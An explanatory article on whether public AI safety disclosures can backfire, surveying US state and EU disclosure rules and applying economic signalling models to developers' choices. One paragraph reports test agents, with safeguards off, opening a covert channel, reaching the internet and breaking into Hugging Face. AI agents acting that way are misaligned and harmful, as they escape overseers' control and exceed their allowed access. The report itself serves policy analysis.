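# Can Public AI Safety Disclosures Make the Outcomes They Report On Worse?

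## What AI safety disclosures are, and how publishing one can do harm

An AI safety disclosure is a report on an AI system's risks, capabilities or safeguards that its maker, an evaluator or a government releases to others. Companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier developers, publish such reports when they release a model. Outside testers publish their own, and since 2025 several American states have required some kinds of disclosure. Most debate about disclosures is over whether developers publish enough and whether what they publish is honest. A less familiar question is whether an honest disclosure can leave the world worse off because of how readers act once they have read it and know that others have too.

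In 2025 Google warned that its Gemini models could, within months, reach a "critical capability level" for cyberattacks, meaning one that "may pose a significant risk of severe harm without appropriate mitigations". Anthropic and OpenAI were warning in the same period that frontier models were "on the cusp" of helping non-experts make biological weapons, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*.

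A warning like Google's reaches different groups on the same day. A team that defends software may drop other work to patch the systems it thinks are most exposed. Regulators consider whether to intervene, and investors consider whether the company is in trouble or ahead of its competitors. A rival developer learns that a capability it was unsure about is achievable. These reactions are reasonable, but each group is also guessing how the others will respond. If the test behind the warning was faulty, they are all relying on the same faulty result.

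### What developers publish, and who reads it

The most familiar disclosure is the system card, or model card, which accompanies a new model and describes how the developer tested it and what safeguards it has. A risk report uses the test results to support a judgment about how much danger remains. A safety framework comes earlier and sets out which capabilities the company would consider dangerous and what it will do if a model reaches them. Outside evaluations come from organizations that did not build the model, such as the nonprofit METR or the UK's AI Security Institute. Incident reports describe something that has already gone wrong.

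These documents contain different kinds of information. A framework consists mostly of promises and includes little about how dangerous any one model is. System cards, risk reports and evaluations are attempts to measure that danger, so they can be wrong about it. An incident report provides more certain evidence because it records an event, though one event may be a poor guide to the next.

Disclosures also differ in who can read them. Anyone can read a published system card, but developers sometimes publish one late or not at all. Transformer notes that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, despite having promised the White House a report for every significant new public model, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Other findings stay with the developer or go only to a government office. Legislators have since passed laws that determine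 who sees some of these findings.

### What the rules require as of December 2026

California's Senate Bill 53 came first, enacted on 29 September 2025 and in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how involved outside evaluators were. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if it involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, because a model helps with weapons,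 commits a crime or cyberattack unsupervised, or escapes control.

Developers also send information to California's Office of Emergency Services, where most of it stays. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Every three months or so, large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will give the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated summary of incidents each year.

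The legislature said it kept such reports secret because they could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident" if the public saw them. An earlier version of the bill included internal-use assessments in its public disclosure requirements, but an analysis by the California Assembly lists their removal among the amendments. So for this class of findings, California has already chosen to keep the duty to report while limiting who can see the reports.

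Developers often run stronger models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, with the usual safeguards off. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, got onto the internet together and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that injures nobody may therefore fall outside the reporting duty, unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

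New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law on 19 December 2025, and an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, keeps California's division between public frameworks and confidential incident reports but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services consider adding reporting or publication requirements by regulation, so more information could become public without a new statute.

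The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed on 6 July 2026, requires AI developers to submit their safety practices to an independent audit. No other American jurisdiction required this at the time, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Under the act, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must have access to unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit checks whether the developer complied with the act and does not newly measure how dangerous a model is. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

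In California, safety reports are public by default, with redactions as the exception, but the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice directs them mainly to officials. The European Commission published the code in July 2025 as a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they meet the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, signatories send their framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. They publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate the risks.

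| Rule | Status in December 2026 | For anyone to read | For officials only |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Safety framework; transparency report with each new model | Incidents within 15 days; quarterly summaries of internal-use risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | As in California | Incidents within 72 hours; quarterly summaries of internal-use risk |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | As in California, plus a redacted copy of a yearly outside audit | Incidents within 72 hours; quarterly summaries of internal-use risk |
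| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Open to signature since 2025 | Summaries, where necessary to assess or mitigate risk | Full framework and model reports; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, by severity |

California may adopt more rules. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom's office recommended mandatory state standards, independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, wider incident reporting, and a power to order a dangerous model shut down. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. None of this is law yet. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged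 to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. In Congress, the frontier provisions of a draft federal bill closely follow the three state laws, though Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* described the bill's prospects in mid-2026 as uncertain.

All three state laws let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These grounds suit passages that are dangerous in themselves, such as one that would help an attacker or a competitor. They fit less well when every sentence is harmless on its own and the harm comes from many people acting on the document at once. Describing that kind of harm requires a few terms from economics.

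### Signals, common knowledge and the pull toward matching others

The true state, written θ, is the fact that a report is meant to measure. For example, θ could be the percentage of realistic network break-ins that the newest generation of models can complete unaided. Nobody knows θ, but people have noisy information about it, called signals. A public signal is one that everyone sees and knows that everyone else sees, such as a system card that reports 40%. A private signal is one that only one actor has, such as a rival developer's unpublished test result of 20%.

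A signal's precision is one divided by the variance of its error. It is written α for the public signal and β for private ones. If the system card's error has a standard deviation of 10 points, α is 1/100, or 0.01. If the rival's own tests have a standard deviation of 5 points, β is 1/25, or 0.04. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a rival that cares only about being right and has no other information should weight the two by their precision. The card's weight is α/(α + β), or 0.2, and the tests' weight is 0.8. The rival's best estimate is then 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 20 = 24.

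Few developers care only about being right. Suppose each must choose how strict to make its safeguards, on a scale where a danger of 24 calls for safeguards of 24. Stricter safeguards than everyone else's may cost it customers, while laxer ones may draw a regulator's eye. The coordination motive, written r, is how much an actor cares about matching others rather than being right about the true state. It runs from 0 to 1, and an actor with motive r aims at

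(1 − r) × (its estimate of θ) + r × (the average choice it expects from others).

If r is 0.5, a developer who estimates 24 and expects the others to average 36 will choose 30. If the others average 36 because they are following the system card, this developer also moves toward the card without learning anything new about the danger.

Matching sometimes benefits the whole group, as when developers report their test results in the same format so that everyone can compare them. But the group may gain nothing when developers match one another's safeguards merely to avoid standing out. The socially best coordination, r*, is the weight on matching that would be best for everyone together. When the weight actors place on matching, r, is larger than r*, they rely on the public signal more than is good for the group.

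A public signal differs from a fact that many people happen to know because it creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose a regulator writes privately to ten developers to say that a popular safeguard fails. Each developer now knows this but cannot be sure that the others do, so one that delays its next release may expect to lose ground to nine rivals that carry on. If the regulator posts the same letter on its website, each developer can expect the others to be weighing a delay too, and may well act differently even though it has learned nothing more about the safeguard.

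Delay is an example of strategic complements, meaning that each actor wants to do it more when others do it more, since waiting is less of a disadvantage when rivals also wait. Racing can be a complement too, which is why the same market can settle into caution or haste. With strategic substitutes, each actor wants to do something less when others do it more. If five laboratories have already tested a model for some flaw, a sixth test adds less, and the sixth laboratory may reasonably spend its money elsewhere. A public report that everyone trusts can reduce independent testing in this way, even though no one has decided that less testing would be good.

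### What "worse" means, and three routes to it

A disclosure makes outcomes worse if it leads to more expected harm than not publishing the same finding, or sharing it with fewer people, would have.

"Expected" means averaged over how the measurement might have come out and how readers might have responded, so neither a false alarm that wastes a month of defenders' time nor a month without incident proves whether publishing was wise. "The same finding" means that the test is run in every case being compared. "Fewer people" adds the option of limited disclosure, which debates about transparency often skip. Suppose, with invented numbers, that expected harm is 10 if a developer keeps a finding to itself, 7 if it publishes, and 5 if it uses a confidential channel, meaning a way to report a danger to defenders or a regulator without rivals or the public seeing it. Publishing is then much better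 than silence but worse than using the confidential channel.

A noisy public report can do harm when many developers rely on it. Errors in private tests tend to cancel when averaged. If ten developers each rely on their own test, with independent errors of 5 points, the standard deviation of their average error is about 1.6 points. If all ten instead copy one public report that is off by 10 points, their average is also off by 10. The report can therefore lead developers away from better information that they already hold collectively. Overreaction means giving the public signal more weight than is best for the group. Taking too much comfort from a reassuring system card is as hazardous as being too alarmed by a frightening one.

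Tipping works through decisions that make sense only if enough others make them too, such as pausing releases or joining other customers in dropping a supplier. A public report affects these decisions chiefly because each reader knows that the others have seen it. Publication can tip a group into a useful joint pause, or into a harmful mass move away from a product that was no riskier than its competitors. It can also persuade each member of a group that the others will not act. Even an accurate report can have these effects, though an error makes the harmful ones more likely.

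The remaining route to harm is pursuit, a rival's decision to speed up its own research after reading a disclosure. "Our model can now find serious flaws in widely used software" is a warning to defenders, but competitors also learn from it that this is possible and perhaps roughly how far behind they are. Anthropic's announcement of its Claude Mythos Preview model raised the possibility of pursuit acutely. Accuracy doesn't prevent pursuit, because competitors learn more from a warning the more believable it is.

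Publication can also do harm in ways that do not depend on readers' strategies at all, most obviously by handing attackers instructions.

### The case for publishing anyway

None of this makes secrecy the safe default. The case for disclosure is strong, and the legislators who wrote these rules had good reasons.

Public disclosure helps outsiders hold AI developers accountable. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that the companies "kind of both do the homework and grade the homework." Observers could catch Google and OpenAI falling short in 2025 because both companies could be held to public promises and norms. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois allow penalties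 of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

Publishing also lets outsiders find mistakes. One independent analyst, working from the multiple-choice tests that OpenAI published for its o1-preview model, could not tell whether the model met the company's own definition of high biological risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. This was a useful finding that no outsider could have made if OpenAI had kept the tests to itself. It is also direct evidence that a public signal about a grave danger can be very noisy. Transformer further suggests that outside experts might have caught the 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, which is plausible but a guess.

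Disclosure can also inform policy. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments: rules made too early may lock in bad policy, and rules made too late may leave people exposed. In this account, SB 53 is partly a way to produce evidence. Companies disclose what they find, government bodies check it, and lawmakers can then base later laws on more than speculation. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute comparison of the three state laws, John Bailey makes the related argument that lawmakers should begin by requiring disclosure, because detailed rules would soon fall behind the technology.

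These benefits do not all need the same audience, though. Public accountability requires that the public can read the disclosures. Catching errors requires many competent readers, who could in principle work under confidentiality, as the Illinois auditors may have to. Officials need to see evidence for policy, and defenders need to see early warnings, but neither benefit strictly requires that competitors see the information too. Narayan proposes that states share confidential AI safety reports with one another through a platform that financial regulators already use, which would let more officials read the reports without making them public.

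The weak point of any such channel is that it depends on the recipient to act. A confidential warning goes unheeded if the regulator lacks the staff or the will to act on it, and outsiders will have trouble noticing. Publication guards against that, which is a good reason to accept some of the harm it can do.

Someone deciding what to publish, or judging a disclosure rule, can ask the questions in this order, because the early ones take less work to answer and often make the later ones unnecessary.

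1. What does the law already require, and to whom? Discretion begins only where the statute ends.
2. Who would act differently after reading the finding, and what would they do? If nobody would change course, the strategic risks are small and accountability favours publication.
3. How precise is the finding compared with what readers already know? A noisy report adds most where readers have little else to go on, and can do most damage where they have good private information.
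4. How much do readers want to match one another, and does matching do the group any good? This is the comparison of r with r*.
5. Does any important decision work only if enough others join in? If so, is the group near the tipping point, and is the far side better or worse?
6. What would a competitor learn that it does not know or strongly suspect already?
7. Could a smaller audience, or a later date, secure most of the benefit, and would the people in that audience act on what they received?

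## How to calculate whether a noisy public report helps or hurts

Whether a noisy report does good or harm depends largely on how precise it is compared with what readers already know, and on how much those readers want to match one another. *Social Value of Public Information*, a 2002 paper by the economists Morris and Shin, gives a model for calculating the answer from these two quantities. They had central banks in mind, because traders watch official statistics closely and provisional statistics often turn out to be wrong. The mathematics isn't specific to banking, so the traders in the model can be replaced with AI developers deciding how strict to make their safeguards.

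### What each developer wants

Imagine a very large number of developers. Developer i chooses a level of safeguards, aᵢ, and receives the payoff

−(1 − r)(aᵢ − θ)² − r(Lᵢ − L̄).

The first part penalizes safeguards that don't match the true danger, θ. The penalty grows with the square of the miss, so it is four times as large for a miss of 10 points as for a miss of 5. In the second part, Lᵢ is the average squared distance between developer i's choice and everyone else's, and L̄ is the average of Lᵢ across all developers. A developer therefore does well if its choice is closer to the others' choices than its competitors' are. Economists call this a beauty contest, after a newspaper competition described by John Maynard Keynes in which entrants won by picking the faces that most other entrants picked.

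Subtracting L̄ makes the contest zero-sum, so what one developer gains by choosing safeguards close to the others', the others lose. When all the payoffs are added up, the second part cancels and only the developers' distances from θ remain. Social welfare in this model therefore depends only on how well safeguards fit the danger. Similarity between developers adds nothing to it, so the socially best coordination, r*, is zero. The assumption that matching has no social value is strong, since it sometimes does, and other payoffs can reverse the result.

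A developer maximises this payoff by following the rule given earlier, with weight 1 − r on its own estimate of θ and weight r on the average choice it expects. If every developer knew θ, they would all choose θ, and private and social interests would coincide. These interests also coincide if developers have no tests of their own, because they all follow the public report. Their expected squared miss is then 1/α, so a more precise report is always better. Private and social interests conflict only when developers have private information that a public report can displace.

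### What I think others think

In the earlier example, a system card reports 40% and a rival's own tests come out at 20%. Giving the card a weight of 0.2 and its own tests 0.8, the rival estimates the true figure at 24%. To choose its safeguards, it also needs to guess what the other developers believe. It can't see their tests, but it expects them to centre on the true figure, so its best guess for their average result is also 24%. It knows that the other developers have all read the card too, so it expects their average estimate to be 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 24, or 27.2%.

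The others are making the same kind of guess, so the rival has to consider what they think others think. This next guess is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 27.2, or about 29.8. One more round gives 31.8, and further rounds approach 40. Each round shifts a fifth of the private test result's remaining weight to the card. In general, a developer's own signal has weight β/(α + β) in its estimate of θ, the square of that in its guess about others' estimates, the cube in the next guess, and so on towards zero.

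Each inference in this chain is correct, and every developer knows exactly how noisy the card is. The card gains influence because it is the only evidence that each developer knows the others also have.

The final choice is a blend of all these guesses. The plain estimate of θ has weight 1 − r, the guess about others' estimates has weight (1 − r)r, the next has (1 − r)r², and the series continues. Adding it up gives the public signal a weight of

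α/(α + β(1 − r)),

where the statistically correct weight is α/(α + β). A shorter route leads to the same place. Suppose every other developer puts weight k on its own tests. The best reply is then to put weight β(1 − r + rk)/(α + β) on one's own. In equilibrium that weight must also equal k, which gives k = β(1 − r)/(α + β(1 − r)), and the card gets the rest. Morris and Shin prove that this is the only equilibrium, so there is no second, calmer way for the same developers to behave.

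The coordination motive in effect multiplies the precision of private evidence by 1 − r. At r = 0.8, developers act as if their own tests were a fifth as precise as they really are. The card's weight rises from 0.20 to 0.56, and the rival sets its safeguards at about 31, although its best estimate of the danger is 24.

### The expected loss, and two tests

A developer's miss has two sources: the card's error, multiplied by the weight on the card, and its own tests' error, multiplied by the remaining weight. Squaring and averaging gives the expected loss from publishing:

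(α + (1 − r)²β)/(α + (1 − r)β)².

Without a public report, developers rely on their own tests, and the expected loss is 1/β. We can use the formula to answer two different questions.

One is whether a slightly more precise report would be better than the present one. Greater precision shrinks the report's error, but it also persuades everyone to lean on the report harder. Differentiating the loss with respect to α shows that the second effect wins, and a small gain in precision hurts, when

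α < (2r − 1)(1 − r)β.

The other question is whether to publish at all. Setting the loss from publishing above 1/β and simplifying, publication is worse than silence when

α < (2r − 1)β, or equivalently r > (1 + α/β)/2.

Both kinds of harm require r to be above one half. In this model, a public report can't make developers worse off, however noisy it is, if they care at least as much about being right as about matching. When r is above one half, the two tests can give different results. The publish-or-not condition covers a wider range of reports than the small-gain condition, so some reports should not be published as they are, even though improving them would help.

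Raising private precision, β, always reduces the loss, so helping developers test their own models better is safe in a way that publishing is not. But it also means that a public report must be more precise to help, because well-informed readers lose more when they rely on the report instead of what they already know. Morris and Shin's rule of thumb is that officials facing a well-informed audience should release public information only if they can make it very precise.

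### An example with numbers

Let r be 0.8 and β be 4. These values are illustrative, and the real ones for AI are an empirical question. If one unit stands for ten percentage points, the tests in the running example have a precision of 4 and the card has a precision of 1.

| Precision of the card (α) | Card's typical error, in points | Statistically correct weight | Weight developers give it | Expected loss | Typical miss in safeguards, in points |
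|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No card | – | – | – | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| 0.48 | 14.4 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 6.0 |
| 2.4 | 6.5 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 4.2 |

Without the card, the loss is 0.25. Publishing the card with precision 1 raises the loss to 0.36, even though the card contains information about the danger. If developers gave the card the statistically correct weight of 0.20, the loss would instead fall to 0.20. The card's noise, an error all the developers now share, accounts for 0.31 of the 0.36, and the noise in their own tests accounts for the other 0.05.

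The loss peaks at α = 0.48, where the small-gain test changes sign, and falls back to what it would be with no publication at α = 2.4. A card as precise as the developers' own tests lowers the loss to 0.18, so publishing it is clearly right.

The hump has an awkward consequence for redaction. Suppose a developer holds a result with precision 4 and, out of caution, releases only a vague version with precision 1. The loss is then 0.36, which is worse than releasing the full result and worse than releasing nothing. Morris and Shin describe the best policy as "bang-bang": publish the most precise report available, or don't publish. (Redaction that removes attack instructions is a different matter, since it need not make the measurement of danger any less precise.)

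Waiting for more data is another way to raise α. Morris and Shin report that Australia began publishing its balance-of-trade figures quarterly instead of monthly because officials thought noise in the monthly figures made financial markets too volatile.

### Svensson's objection, and the reply

The economist Lars Svensson thought many readers had the 2002 paper's message backwards when they took it as an argument for officials to say less. *The Economist* had headlined its piece on the paper "It's not always good to talk". In a comment that reuses the original's title, *Social Value of Public Information*, Svensson (2006) keeps the model unchanged and asks how noisy a public signal has to be before it does harm.

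The main argument uses the small-gain test. The product (2r − 1)(1 − r) is at most one eighth, which it reaches when r is three quarters. A small gain in precision can therefore hurt only if the public signal is less than one eighth as precise as each private one, and the threshold is even lower for any other r. Svensson thinks a central bank's signal is very unlikely to be that imprecise, because the bank spends far more on gathering and analysing data than any single firm does, and cites evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts beat private ones.

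Svensson then compares publishing with silence. Since r is below 1, the hurdle (2r − 1)β is always below β. A report at least as precise as a private signal is therefore better than silence, however strongly people want to match one another.

Another point in the comment matters a good deal for AI. "Silence" in the model means no public information of any kind, and that never happens. Suppose, in the example above, that developers already share some vague public knowledge about the danger, with a precision of only 0.2, which is typically off by 22 points. Their loss is then 0.36 before anyone publishes the card. If the card's error is independent of the error in that knowledge, the precisions add, so publishing the card raises the total from 0.2 to 1.2. The loss falls to 0.34, so the card helps slightly here, although it did harm when there was no other public information.

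Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted Svensson's conclusions in their reply, *Social value of public information*, published in the same issue of the *American Economic Review*. They noted, however, that the publish-or-not test is more relevant to someone deciding whether to disclose. The one-eighth bound does not apply to that decision. The test can be hard to pass when r is close to 1. At r = 0.95, a report must be at least 90% as precise as readers' private signals for publishing it to be better than staying silent. They concluded that whether real reports pass the test is an empirical question that depends on the context.

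This is right, but the one-eighth figure can mislead when quoted on its own. The card with precision 1 is a quarter as precise as the developers' tests, which is twice Svensson's bound. Making it more precise would therefore help, but publishing it when the public had no other information would still do harm. A regulator asking for one more evaluation in a system card that will be published anyway should use the small-gain test, for which Svensson's result is strongly reassuring. A developer holding an unpublished finding should use the other test, counting whatever the public already knows as part of the starting point.

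Morris and colleagues also challenged both sides' assumption that the public and private errors are independent. In their example, two people each have a private signal whose error is partly their own and partly due to mistaken conventional wisdom that they share. The central bank can publish its best estimate, which uses data contaminated by the same mistake, or a cruder estimate that avoids it. With r at only 0.5, and with one natural choice for the degree of contamination, the best estimate has half the error variance of the crude one but leads to a loss of 0.39, compared with 0.35 for the crude one. Something similar could happen if an outside evaluator scored a model on the same leaked test questions that developers use internally. The evaluator's report would look precise but repeat the developers' mistake.

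In the example, the loss with no public report would be 0.50, higher than with either estimate. The example therefore bears on what to publish, not on whether to publish. Svensson had also answered it in a footnote. If the bank simply averaged the private signals, the shared mistake would carry less weight in its data, and publishing the best estimate would raise welfare. The loss would then be 0.20 under the formula in the reply.

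Other work mostly supports Svensson's position. Morris and Shin's own *Web Appendix for "Social Value of Public Information"* (2002) analyzes a case where the true state is either yes or no, such as whether an AI model has crossed a danger threshold. In that case, more accurate public information can do harm only if private signals are right at least 97% of the time. If private signals are less accurate than that, any public report, however weak, is at least as good as silence. *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (Ui, 2022) considers people who can pay for private information. It finds that a policymaker who doesn't know what they pay, and plans for the worst case, should always prefer more precise public information.

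### When society cares about the average

The calculations so far measure harm to each developer separately. For some purposes, such as judging how much the whole industry spends on defending software, the average across developers matters more. Morris and Shin consider this variant with n players, and its results are much less favorable to publication.

The reason is the one met earlier: private errors tend to cancel in an average, and the public report's error does not. If each of n developers puts weight w on the report, the expected squared miss of their average choice is

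w²/α + (1 − w)²/(nβ).

The best value of w is α/(α + nβ), which shrinks towards zero as the number of developers grows. With ten developers and the numbers used above, it is about 0.02. Developers who want to match one another will still give the card a weight of 0.56.

Publication raises the expected squared miss of the ten developers' average from 0.025 to 0.31, and the typical miss from 1.6 points to 5.6. Svensson's guarantee for equally precise reports also fails here. A report with precision 4, the same as one developer's tests, gives an expected squared miss of 0.17, about seven times the figure under silence. To beat silence, the report has to be more than n − 2(1 − r) times as precise as one developer's tests. Here that is 9.6 times, so it would have to be nearly as precise as all ten developers' tests pooled.

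This kind of harm can occur without a coordination motive. If r were zero and each developer gave the card its statistically correct weight of 0.20, each would be better informed, but the group's average would still have an expected squared miss of 0.056, more than double what it would be without the card. The general formula in the web appendix also covers intermediate cases. At r = 0.3, harm becomes possible if society puts a weight of 0.28 on the average being right and 0.7 on each individual being right.

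How much of this applies to AI depends on what the average is used to measure. It is sensible for total spending or total testing effort, but poor for safeguards if a single lax developer can cause a catastrophe, because another developer's excessive caution doesn't make up for that.

The cancellation also depends on the errors being independent, and Morris and Shin call their example "rather simplistic" on this point. If half the variance of each developer's error came from a source they all shared, such as a common benchmark, ten developers' average would typically be off by 3.7 points without a public report, instead of 1.6. In the web appendix, Morris and Shin also show that people discount a private signal less when it correlates more closely with other people's private signals. A test that every laboratory runs will therefore start to work like a public signal even if nobody publishes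 the results.

### A handful of developers

The original model has a continuum of players, meaning so many that no single one affects the average. Frontier AI is much more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most resources together probably have a little under half of the world's AI computing power. The field is widening at the lower end, but it is still far from a continuum. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar work in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024.

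If each developer simply wants to be near the average of its rivals, with motive r, the equilibrium weights are the same for two developers as for infinitely many. But the zero-sum payoff in the original model gives small groups a weaker motive, because a developer that moves towards its few rivals also brings them closer to the crowd, and so loses part of its advantage over them. With five developers and r = 0.8, each behaves as if r were about 0.71. The card with precision 1 still does harm, but the loss is 0.28 instead of 0.36. With three developers the effective r is 0.57, and publishing the card is slightly better than not publishing it.

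The number of participants can matter in other settings too. *Characterizing Social Value of Information* (Ui and Yoshizawa, 2013) studies firms that sell an identical product and must decide how much to make before they know demand. With two firms, more precise public information always raises expected profits. With three or more, it can lower them, and with four or more, more precise private information can lower them too.

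In a small group, the effect of a public report also depends on who is trying to match whom. Murayama (2025), in *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, gives each player its own list of others to match and counts successful matching as a benefit to society. If all players care equally about matching, public information always helps. It can hurt when a small, tightly linked core overreacts to the public signal and players on the edge have to follow.

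In one example, two leading laboratories watch each other closely, with a coordination motive of 0.95, and a smaller developer watches one of them with a motive of 0.2. If private tests are 19 times as precise as the public report, publication leaves the smaller developer worse off. The leaders' decisions shift with the report's noise, so the smaller developer has to choose between responding to the danger and matching the leaders. The leaders gain because the report helps them coordinate, and by Murayama's formula, the group as a whole loses only if there are at least seven such smaller developers.

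Again, only a very noisy report can do harm. In this arrangement, publication can hurt a follower only if private tests supply more than about 81% of a developer's total precision, whatever the motives. In the running example they supply 80%, just under the threshold, so the card that did harm among identical developers would do none here.

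## When acting alike is valuable, and when publication discourages independent testing

Morris and Shin's warning about noisy reports rests on a payoff in which matching others is worth nothing to society. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, dropped that assumption. They compare the coordination motive, r, with the socially best coordination, r*. (They write these as α and α*. The formulas below keep α for the precision of the public signal.)

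### How much matching is worth

An error in a public report moves all developers' safeguards in the same direction, while errors in private tests scatter them around the average. The value of r* depends on which of these society minds more:

r* = 1 − (social cost of shared error ÷ social cost of scatter).

If scatter and shared error are equally harmful, r* is 0, which is Morris and Shin's case. If scatter is twice as harmful, r* is 0.5. If shared error is more harmful, r* is negative, and it has no lower limit when only the industry's average matters.

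To find the best use of information, Angeletos and Pavan imagine a planner who can tell each developer how to weigh its evidence but can't pool what the developers know. The planner would give the public signal a weight of

α/(α + β(1 − r*)).

Developers left to themselves use the same formula with r in place of r*, so they overreact only if r is greater than r*. The expected loss from publishing becomes

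((1 − r*)α + (1 − r)²β)/(α + (1 − r)β)².

In the earlier example, with r = 0.8, β = 4 and a system card of precision α = 1, r* was 0 and publication raised the loss from 0.25 to 0.36. If r* is 0.5 instead, the best weight on the card rises from 0.20 to 0.33. Developers still overreact, because they give the card a weight of 0.56 in both cases. But publication now lowers the loss from 0.25 to 0.20, because the card reduces the scatter among developers' actions, which matters more to society when r* is higher.

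The break-even point in this example is r* = 0.35. Setting the loss above 1/β gives the general rule that publishing is worse than silence when

α < (2r − 1 − r*)β.

So publishing a card does harm only if r* is below 2r − 1, a stricter condition than overreaction. If r = 0.8 and r* is at least 0.6, publishing a card is better than publishing nothing, however noisy the card is.

Angeletos and Pavan explain the result by separating the accuracy of information from its commonality. Accuracy is the total precision of each developer's information, and commonality is the correlation between developers' forecasting errors. The card raises accuracy from 4 to 5 and commonality from 0 to 0.2. If fully informed developers would choose what is best for society, greater accuracy always helps, so publication can do harm only by raising commonality.

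### Formats, pauses and danger thresholds

A shared format for incident reports has a high r* because most of the benefit comes from everyone using the same one. A joint pause can also have a high r*. Suppose developers have agreed to stop training until they fix a flaw and are estimating how long the fix will take. The first to resume may undo much of the benefit of the others' restraint, so a common restart date that is a month off could be better than scattered dates that are right on average.

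A danger threshold is different. Suppose a published evaluation suggests that models become dangerous when they complete 60% of test break-ins, but the true figure is 40%. If every developer adopts the 60% threshold, none will add extra safeguards before releasing a model that scores 50%. If they set thresholds separately, some would probably be stricter, and the first to find trouble could warn the rest. Here r* is probably zero or negative.

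These values of r* are judgments, but they suggest that a disclosure standard could set the same layout and units for every report while requiring each developer to justify its own threshold.

A desire to match others is not always wasteful, even when competition produces it. In an example from Angeletos and Pavan, each investor's return rises with total investment. Investors ignore the benefit they bring to one another, so r* is twice r, and more precise public information always helps. Tools for monitoring AI models might work like this if they improve as more developers contribute to them.

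Not publishing can also be a mistake. Murayama shows that a player on the edge of a network may withhold a finding because the players at the center would overreact to it, even when publishing it would benefit the group as a whole.

### When accurate information leads to worse choices

Fully informed developers may not choose what is best for society, so an accurate report can do harm even if nobody overreacts to it.

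In another of Angeletos and Pavan's examples, investors learn about two sources of profit. The return from the first is entirely a gain to society, but a fraction λ of the return from the second comes at other people's expense. An investor who learns that the second source is large invests more, and in their model investment costs take up half the extra return. If λ is above one half, the harm to others exceeds the investor's net gain, so any information about the second source, public or private, lowers welfare.

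Competitors learn from a system card how dangerous a capability is, and they may also learn how many customers they could take from one another by releasing it early. Better information about the danger helps them choose safeguards. But if most of the gain from an early release comes from rivals' sales, knowing more about the customers could leave competitors worse off as a group.

In *Cycles, Gaps, and the Social Value of Information*, Angeletos, Iovino and La'O (2011) find the same division in a model of the whole economy. More precise information always helps when changes in technology and tastes drive the business cycle, however strongly firms want to match one another, but it can do harm when the cycle is driven by changes in monopoly power or other market distortions. They conclude from estimates for the United States that the helpful case is more plausible.

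### When actors want to differ

Safety research that anyone can use is often a strategic substitute, meaning that the more of it others do, the less an organization gains from doing its own. In that case, the coordination motive r is negative, and organizations give the public signal less weight than is statistically correct.

Let r be −1, with the same precisions as before. Suppose a public report rates the seriousness of a flaw at 40 and a laboratory's own tests rate it at 20. The laboratory's best estimate is 24, but it sets its research effort at about 22 because it expects other laboratories to have read the report and responded, which leaves less for it to do. The other laboratories haven't seen its test result, so it gives that result more weight, 0.89 instead of 0.80.

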